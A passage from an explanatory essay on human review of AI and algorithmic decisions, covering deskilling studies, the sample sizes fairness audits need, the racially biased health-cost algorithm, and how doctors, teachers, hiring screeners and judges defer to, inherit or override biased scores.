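Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such AI after they had begun to use it. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

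The study was observational and compared two periods, with no group of doctors who carried on without AI. The patients, the season or the doctors' working conditions could also have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that workload might explain the result, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tired or hurried doctors could find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

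The result is also harder to interpret because the detection rate in procedures with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' unaided rate in the first. Given how much the AI helped in the randomised trials, this suggests that something else may have reduced detection in both kinds of procedure. Deskilling is still possible, since the AI might have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own searching.

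Even if the AI caused the decline, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a visual skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and so searched less actively when working without the AI. That would be more a drop in effort than a loss of skill, though patients would be at risk either way.

A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test both groups unaided. Telling a random half of each group that experts would audit their results could help distinguish lost skill from lower effort. *Augmentation or erosion*, which drew on a search of the medical literature in July and August 2026, found no direct evidence of deskilling apart from the Polish study.

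Some deskilling may be acceptable if AI improves detection enough overall. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, as in the larger of the two gains above, while regular use lowers the unaided rate by 6 percentage points to 34.4%. The doctor's average rate would still be higher than before unless they worked without AI in more than about 70% of procedures, although patients who had a colonoscopy without AI would be worse off. In the Polish data, however, detection was lower after the introduction of AI whether or not the doctor used it.

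This calculation concerns the total number of patients found to have an adenoma. It doesn't show whether a doctor can still notice the growths that the AI misses, and catching those is the main reason to want an expert reviewer.

### Learning with an assistant

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill that Bainbridge worried workers would lose. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

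The engineers with AI scored 50% on the quiz on average, compared with 67% for those without it. Those with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), which is the skill they would need to review an AI's code later.

Within the AI group, engineers who delegated the coding or repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or followed up generated code with questions about how it worked, tended to do well. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The quiz also came immediately after a short task, so it did not measure what they would have learned over months of work.

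Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, students with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48% more problems correctly than students without AI, but they scored 17% lower than that group on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, raised practice performance by 127% and largely removed the harm to exam scores.

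Both experiments randomly assigned access to AI and tested people on material they were still learning, so they support the explanation that people failed to acquire a skill. They do not show that AI erodes a skill someone has already mastered. The Turkish result suggests that the harm depends partly on whether the assistant does the exercise for the learner.

Comparable evidence for trainee doctors is more limited. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes concerns that trainees may accept fluent output before forming their own list of possible diagnoses, but notes that these come largely from opinion papers and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a language model can improve trainees' immediate diagnostic performance. A hospital that judges trainees only by their results with AI could therefore mistake the system's competence for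 theirs. It would also have to test them on cases without AI to find out whether they will be able to review the system's output.

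## Why biased automated decisions go unnoticed

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a system's outputs that disadvantages some group or kind of case. Even a skilled reviewer who checks every output can miss it, because bias is a pattern across many cases and the reviewer sees one case at a time. If a system rejects a qualified applicant, the reviewer may be unable to tell from that case alone whether the cause was bias or an isolated mistake.

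### How many cases it takes to see a gap

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from group A and 15% of those from group B. After 100 qualified applicants from each group, there should be about 10 wrong rejections in group A and 15 in group B. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) = 0.047

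or 4.7 percentage points. The true gap of 5 points is therefore only about one standard error. About one time in six, group B would have no more wrong rejections than group A, and a statistical test at the usual 5% level would detect the gap only about one time in five.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an auditor needs. For two groups of equal size, it becomes

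cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in A + variance in B) / gap²

where each variance is the error rate multiplied by one minus the error rate. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the example, the variances are 0.09 and 0.1275, so the auditor needs about 680 qualified applicants from each group.

Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. If the system wrongly rejected 12% of group B instead of 15%, the auditor would need about 3,800 qualified applicants from each group. Uneven group sizes also increase the number needed. With the original 5-point gap, the total would rise from about 1,400 to 4,300 if group B made up only a tenth of qualified applicants.

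Auditors often have much less data than this. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* found that bias tests at the sample sizes common in educational data mining tend to have too little statistical power. The problem is worse for combinations of characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that data on such groups can be too sparse for any meaningful conclusion about unfair treatment.

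A single reviewer might take years to see 680 qualified applicants from a minority group, and would have to keep a tally to notice the gap. Ten reviewers who each saw 70 from each group would together have enough data only if someone combined their records.

Careful review can reduce the harm from a bias that nobody has noticed. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from group A and 15% from group B. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors in both groups, the rates fall to 4% and 6%. Qualified applicants from group B are still 1.5 times as likely to be wrongly rejected, but it happens to fewer people in both groups. This assumes that the reviewers' own prejudices don't lead them to catch a smaller share of the errors in group B.

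### Outcomes that nobody sees

These calculations also assume that someone knows which rejections were wrong. An auditor who has only a system's decisions and people's group membership can compare rejection rates between groups. But the groups may contain different shares of qualified applicants, so rejection rates alone can neither establish bias nor rule it out. To compare wrong rejections, the auditor needs to know who was qualified. This comparison can also need a larger sample. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicted income, it took about 1.6 times as many cases.

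Organisations often cannot find out whether the people they rejected were qualified, because their own decisions determine which outcomes they see. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Similarly, a lender sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

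A lender that automates loan decisions gets one-sided evidence about its mistakes. Someone has to explain each bad loan, but a wrongly refused applicant leaves and the mistake goes unnoticed. Staff who learn only from bad loans may conclude that the system is too lenient, even if it is too strict with one group. If the lender retrains the system only on people it accepted, the new version will also lack evidence about those it refused.

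One solution is to approve a small random sample of the loan applicants the system would refuse and see how many repay. This costs money, and in areas such as bail it could put other people at risk. A cheaper option is to ask experts to reassess a random sample of refusals without telling them what the system decided. This shows whether the experts disagree with the system, but they could make the same mistakes.

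### A health score that predicted cost

An organisation can have complete data on outcomes and still miss a bias if it recorded the wrong outcome. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how it worked at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

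The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received more information about the patient and considered whether to enrol them.

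The score looked neutral because the algorithm did not use race and passed a common fairness test called calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome regardless of group. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

However, the algorithm predicted medical spending, while the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care. Spending was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity people care about. It was a poor proxy for comparing these two groups because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and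 discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

Researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health instead of their costs. Outside researchers can rarely do this because companies keep their algorithms secret, but this team had the scores, the claims data behind them and the health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors recorded diagnoses.

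To estimate how much this mattered, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a realistic correction would be smaller. The team also trained new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Both figures are well below the simulation's 46.5%, but changing what the algorithm predicted nearly doubled the share.

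The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had been reviewing many of these patients individually, but their review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors were not wholly responsible for the result.

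The bias would have been hard to see in a consulting room. Patients with the same score vary widely in health, so a Black patient with five chronic illnesses would not have looked unusual. To notice the problem, a doctor would have had to compare many Black and white patients with similar scores.

### What human interpretation consists of

The doctors had more information than the algorithm, but they also needed to know how to interpret its score. Interpreting an output means working out what it measures, whether it fits the case and what to do in response.

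A doctor who thinks the score measures the risk of illness will find a low one reassuring. If the doctor knows that it predicts spending, they can ask whether the patient is healthy or has just received little care. The score measures the same thing for every patient, so an organisation can establish once what that is and tell all its reviewers.

Reviewers also need to judge whether the system was built for the kind of case they are reviewing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) lists warning signs for medical systems, such as testing a model at only one institution or not reporting its performance for different groups. These signs help a hospital decide how far to trust a system in general, but the reviewer must still recognise an unusual case. For example, if a patient hardly saw a doctor last year, a score calculated from insurance claims is based on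 little data.

A reviewer may also have evidence that the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy, and they argue that full automation may not be the best choice when people have such information. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports that teachers made a similar point in comments after a grading experiment. One teacher asked whether an AI could allow for a student's illness or for lessons missed because the teacher was away.

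Some of this additional evidence is relevant to what should be done with an output, not to whether the output is accurate. Another teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. That is a serious reason to consider the consequences of a low grade, but it doesn't mean the AI graded the work wrongly. Reviewers who confuse the two questions may start changing accurate outputs for some people but not others.

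Sometimes only the affected person can tell that a decision rests on wrong or incomplete information. A refused applicant may know that the file contains someone else's debt or that a drop in income was temporary. The applicant may also be the only source of evidence that the refusal was wrong, since the organisation never sees what would have happened if it had accepted them. However, complaints are a poor measure of bias, because people with more time, knowledge or confidence are more likely to appeal. Complaints also achieve little if officials assume that the system is right, as thousands of parents found in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

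### When professionals can see the evidence

Professionals may leave an error in place even when they have the information to correct it. Goulas and colleagues tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Four answers were correct in the harsh version, so a fair mark was 8, while only one was correct in the lenient version, so a fair mark was 2. The experimenters randomly attributed the mark to an AI or a human colleague and asked the teachers to give their own mark.

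| Version | Average distance from the fair mark, "human" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error uncorrected when they believed it came from an AI. The widely reported figure of 22% is based on a gap of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for differences between teachers. The unadjusted gap was 0.20 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

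The overall size of the errors seems more important than the effect of the label, so an employer that worried only about deference to AI would miss most of the problem. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points from the fair mark, so an average distance of 1.38 means that nearly half of the harsh error remained even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. Teachers corrected the lenient mark even less. Some may have had good reasons to weight the answers differently, but the results were similar when the researchers allowed the fair mark to vary by a point.

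It isn't clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues' analysis suggests that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they thought the AI was competent. But teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own marks. In *Monash University's Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as "the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade". The effect was statistically significant in each of those groups, but some of the confidence intervals being compared overlap, so the difference between groups is less certain than the effect.

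The teachers had to correct one visible error, whereas *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could detect a faulty pattern across a series of cases. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive, but the two groups responded identically. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

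In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Each physician left about ten more patients untreated in the second group than in the first, so about five fewer recovered. Afterwards, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

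This is only weak evidence that physicians failed to learn. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to tell how much the treatment helped that group. A careful statistician with the same 60 patients could not have ruled out a difference as large as the one the physicians reported. The physicians' own treatment decisions had limited the evidence against the classification, much as a lender's refusals do.

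The second experiment is more convincing. Its 118 physicians saw 70% of patients recover with or without the treatment, so the treatment was useless and the correct rating was 0. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the treatment's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Here the evidence was strong enough to correct them, since an analyst with the average physician's results would usually have estimated an effect within about 40 points of zero for the first group and 35 for the second.

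Both groups of physicians knew nothing about the disease except the AI's labels and whether patients recovered, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the classification might therefore have been a reasonable response to uncertainty, though this does not explain why the physicians thought a useless treatment worked. No group received labels from a human expert, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect was specific to AI. An earlier study by the same team found similar errors among lay people given classifications that were not attributed to an AI.

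### Case review and audits across cases

Case reviewers check whether the system got an individual case right, while auditors look for patterns across many cases. Organisations need both kinds of check because they reveal different faults.

| Fault | Reviewer looking at one case | Auditor looking across cases |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact in a person's file | Can find it by checking records or asking the person | Usually misses it unless the same mistake recurs |
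| An unusual circumstance that the system doesn't take into account | Can find it if someone raises it | Usually misses it because it is rare |
| Wrong rejection rates of 10% and 15% | May correct some of the errors but can't see the gap | Can find it with enough cases and reliable evidence of who was qualified |
| A poor proxy, such as cost for health need | May suspect it if they know what the score predicts | Can find it by comparing the score with the real aim |
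| Wrong refusals with no recorded outcome | May learn of them through appeals | Can estimate them only by collecting new evidence |

An audit can also miss a bias by making the wrong comparison. An auditor who compared the health algorithm's scores with later costs would have found almost no racial bias. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes another test, in which an experimenter creates two profiles that differ only in a detail related to ethnicity, such as a name, and checks whether the decision changes. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right decision, but this test would also have missed the problem in the health algorithm because the algorithm did not use race.

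The same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial discrimination because its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated.

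An example shows how both can be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and a system labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk. If 80% of the people with that label reoffend in each group, the label is equally accurate for both. But the system has wrongly labelled 10 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). More data would not settle which measure matters, so the auditor has to decide whether it is more important that the label means the same thing in both groups or that people who do not reoffend are equally likely to receive it.

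## How human reviewers take on or add to a system's bias

Organisations often add a human reviewer to make an automated system fairer, but this can fail even if the reviewer looks at every case. Reviewers may follow biased advice, or learn the bias and repeat it when they work without the system. They may also accept advice more readily when it matches their own prejudices, so even an unbiased system can lead to unequal decisions.

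### Following biased hiring advice

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. To test how much protection human review gives, Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations.

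In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs, all from men, and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. The researchers had checked that the four qualified CVs were about equally good. Names and memberships of student and cultural organisations indicated each candidate's race.

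Participants chose without AI in the first round and saw simulated AI recommendations in the next three. One set of recommendations was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either copied or reversed racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three language models. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

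Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates were favoured, meaning that two of the three chosen were white.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
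| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants who worked without AI showed no clear racial preference, so the bias in the other rows came mainly from the AI's recommendations. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They differed reliably only when the AI was severely biased, and even then not by much.

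The 90% figure measures how often white candidates as a group got two of the three places, not an individual candidate's chance of an interview. In that condition, a white candidate's chance was about 95% and a non-white candidate's was 55%. Without AI, both were about 75%. The gap with AI is large and unfair, but much smaller than 90% against 10%.

The design also made the advice easy to follow, because the candidates were about equally qualified and participants gave up little by accepting a recommendation. Anyone who accepted both severely biased recommendations automatically favoured the recommended group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, although those with more did not seem to resist the bias better.

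Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results support this only in part, since severe bias was the easiest to see and moved people furthest. The best evidence for her view comes from participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them. Their choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it ran against them. These participants may have recognised the familiar form of discrimination and missed the unfamiliar one, but this analysis was exploratory.

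Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates.

### Repeating the bias without the system

A biased system could also affect decisions people make without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants learned to diagnose it by judging whether a tissue image contained more dark or more light cells. An AI then labelled 60 images. It mislabelled all ten that had a 40/60 split between the two colours and labelled the other 50 correctly.

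In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten images, compared with 0.7 for those without it (d = 0.59, a medium-sized effect). Both groups made almost no mistakes on the other images, so the task was easy.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, continued after the AI was removed. People misclassified 35% of the critical images while they had the AI and 18% afterwards. The group that never used it misclassified 6% and 5% in the same two phases. The researchers also added images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Former AI users classified 58% of these in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 43% for the other group. The AI had never labelled images of this kind, so its former users had apparently extended its mistake to them.

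In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, in different orders.

| Order | Errors on critical images, first phase | Errors on critical images, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

People who began without the AI had shown they could do the task, yet they followed its errors as often as the other participants. Removing the AI made no significant difference for those who began with it. About 81% of participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that a system errs was not enough to stop people from copying it.

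Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments show only that the bias continues for a short time after the advice stops. The researchers suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have needed time to start looking carefully again. A test several weeks later would help to distinguish between these explanations. The participants also received no feedback on their answers, and feedback might have corrected their mistakes.

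*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians were repeatedly shown a model's predictions. The clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions, perhaps because they had worked out which criteria the model used. This kind of learning is useful if the model's criteria are good.

### Passing bias back and forth

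People also supply the data that many systems learn from, so bias can pass in both directions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI and then to other people.

Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all the sets to be sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

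The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy as well as biased. Suppose someone's labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A model that always outputs "sad" will match 53% of the labels. One that outputs "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of them. Training therefore rewards the model for turning a slight tendency into a fixed rule. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random labels with a 3-point bias, after which it classified every set as sad. When they added the same bias to otherwise accurate labels, the model's bias stayed at 3 points.

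A new group then judged each set of faces, saw the biased model's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed with them. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also changed. They called 49.9% of sets sad before they began working with the model and 61.4% by the last block of trials.

The bias did not grow when people exchanged answers only with other people. It grew when participants believed the AI was a person, but less than when they knew it was an AI. Both the model's consistency and people's beliefs about AI therefore seem to matter.

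This experiment followed the bias once from people to a model to other people. The researchers did not train a second model on the last group's answers, so it is uncertain whether the bias would keep growing. Interacting with an accurate AI improved people's judgements, which suggests that they were learning from the system in general and not just picking up its faults.

### Accepting advice that matches a stereotype

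If reviewers followed every recommendation, their decisions would be as biased as the system's. They can add bias by overriding recommendations more often for one group than another. Suppose a system recommends approval for 100 equally qualified people in each of two groups, and reviewers override it for 20 people in one group and 30 in the other. The approval rates become 80% and 70%, although the system treated the groups alike.

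Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call one form of this "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. They tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, which conflicted with other evidence about the teacher's performance.

| Study | Participants | More deference to an algorithm than to an expert? | Selective adherence? |
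|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so the problem was prejudice in how participants used advice rather than a particular deference to algorithms.

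The civil servants did not show the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which had recently drawn attention to discrimination by algorithm, had made officials more careful. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of officials unaffected by the scandal. Training, professional norms or chance could also explain the difference.

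They tested for automation bias by measuring whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert. People who deferred far too much to both would pass this test. The three negative results are therefore good evidence against a special deference to algorithms in this task, but they don't show that civil servants generally catch bad advice.

### Bail in Kentucky

Researchers can study these questions in real decisions in American courts, because judges in many states receive a risk score but can depart from it. After an arrest, a judge may release the defendant until trial or set money bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail.

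Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025). In June 2011 the state added a recommendation that judges should not set money bail for defendants with lower scores. The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Her comparison amounts to

effect = (change in lenient bail below the cut-off) − (change in lenient bail above it)

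where "lenient bail" means no money bail, and each change runs from before June 2011 to after. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected all defendants, such as a general move towards leniency. It would not remove another reform that affected only lower-risk defendants.

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 50% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 30%), even though it was based on a score the judges already had. This suggests that judges cared about more than the algorithm's prediction. Albright argues that the recommendation protected them from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face criticism, but less of it if the official advice was to release them.

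Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This resembles selective adherence, but it does not prove prejudice in each override, because a judge may know things about a case that the score leaves out.

Unequal overrides also don't establish that the recommendation made inequality worse. If lenient bail rose from 40% to 60% for white defendants and from 30% to 45% for Black defendants, both rates would have risen by half, but the gap between them would have grown from 10 to 15 percentage points. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the Kentucky reform found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different regional trends.

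Judges' overrides greatly reduced the policy's effect on the number of people in jail. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Bail decisions could change more than releases did because some defendants would have paid money bail and been released anyway.

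### Sentencing in Virginia

An override may reflect a different aim rather than a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentencing changed when Virginia began giving judges scores that estimated the risk of reoffending for people being sentenced for certain serious crimes. They then simulated the sentences that would have resulted if judges had strictly followed the recommendations tied to the scores. The difference between the simulated and actual sentences shows the effect of the judges' discretion.

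In the 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version also found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

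Age is part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who is lenient with a high-risk 19-year-old has made an error by the algorithm's standard, but may have understood the risk and decided that it should not determine the sentence. Strict adherence to the scores would have made sentencing harsher on young defendants relative to older ones, and whether that is fairer depends on the purpose of sentencing.

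### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kosuke Imai and colleagues had stronger evidence about cause and effect because they randomly chose the cases in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score. In their first analysis, published in 2023, they found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

To find out whether the decisions became more accurate, they had to deal with the unseen outcomes of defendants who faced cash bail. Randomisation gets round this problem when the comparison is between judges with and without the score. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants:

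| Outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no misconduct | 560 | 572 |
| Released without cash bail, then misconduct | 140 | 148 |
| Cash bail, so outcome of release unknown | 300 | 280 |

Because assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would have caused no trouble if released. If the judge released 12 more of these people with the score, 12 fewer must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. The judge also released 8 more people who went on to misbehave, so the score prevented four mistakes on balance if both kinds are equally bad. This calculation does not require knowing what the people given cash bail would have done if released.

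In the actual trial, the score's recommendations did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, according to Imai and colleagues' latest results, published in 2025 as *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* Replacing the judge with either the score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

The evidence about replacing judges with the algorithm is less direct, because the algorithm never decided a case alone. The researchers could not observe what would have happened when the algorithm would have released someone but the judge set cash bail, so they could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. An earlier version of the analysis found that the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones.

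### Whether people correct unfair systems

For a reviewer to make a system fairer, it isn't enough for the reviewer to be fair when working alone. The participants in the hiring experiment chose almost evenly without AI and still reproduced its bias. What matters is which outputs the reviewer changes. For qualified people in a given group,

final rate of wrong rejections = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

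where e is the system's rate of wrong rejections, c is the share of these that reviewers correct, and h is the share of the system's correct acceptances that reviewers wrongly reverse. Take the earlier example of a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people in group A and 15% in group B, and suppose that reviewers also wrongly reverse 2% of its correct acceptances in group A and 5% in group B.

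| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points |
| Reviewers correct 60% of wrong rejections | 5.8% | 10.3% | 4.5 points |
| Reviewers correct 10% of wrong rejections | 10.8% | 17.8% | 7.0 points |

In the second row, prejudiced reviewers still leave both groups better off than the system alone would, because they correct so many errors. In the third, reviewers with the same prejudice leave both groups worse off. A reviewer's bias and skill therefore have to be judged together.

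The evidence gives little reason to expect a high c for biased errors. Reviewers left the moderate hiring bias almost entirely uncorrected, along with most of the racial bias in the health score that American hospitals used. As the previous section explained, an individual case often contains no sign of bias. People can correct an unfair system when they have relevant information that it lacks, know what kind of error to look for, and do not limit their scepticism to advice that favours a disadvantaged group.

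### Whether removing people would be fairer

The best case for taking the decision away from people comes from Kentucky. If judges there had followed every lenient recommendation the system made, race could not have affected which lower-risk defendants faced money bail, and many more of those defendants would have been released.

A cut-off would still have left any bias in the score itself. A score that counts past arrests may overstate the risk of people from heavily policed areas, and a cut-off would then consistently treat them more harshly. Removing reviewers is fairer only if the system treats the groups better alone than with its reviewers, by a measure that reflects the purpose of the decision. The Virginia judges' leniency towards the young and the Wisconsin results are both reasons to doubt that this is true everywhere.

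Reviewers also differ from one another. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the risk posed by detained defendants. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share. This keeps a judge from looking inaccurate merely for being lenient.

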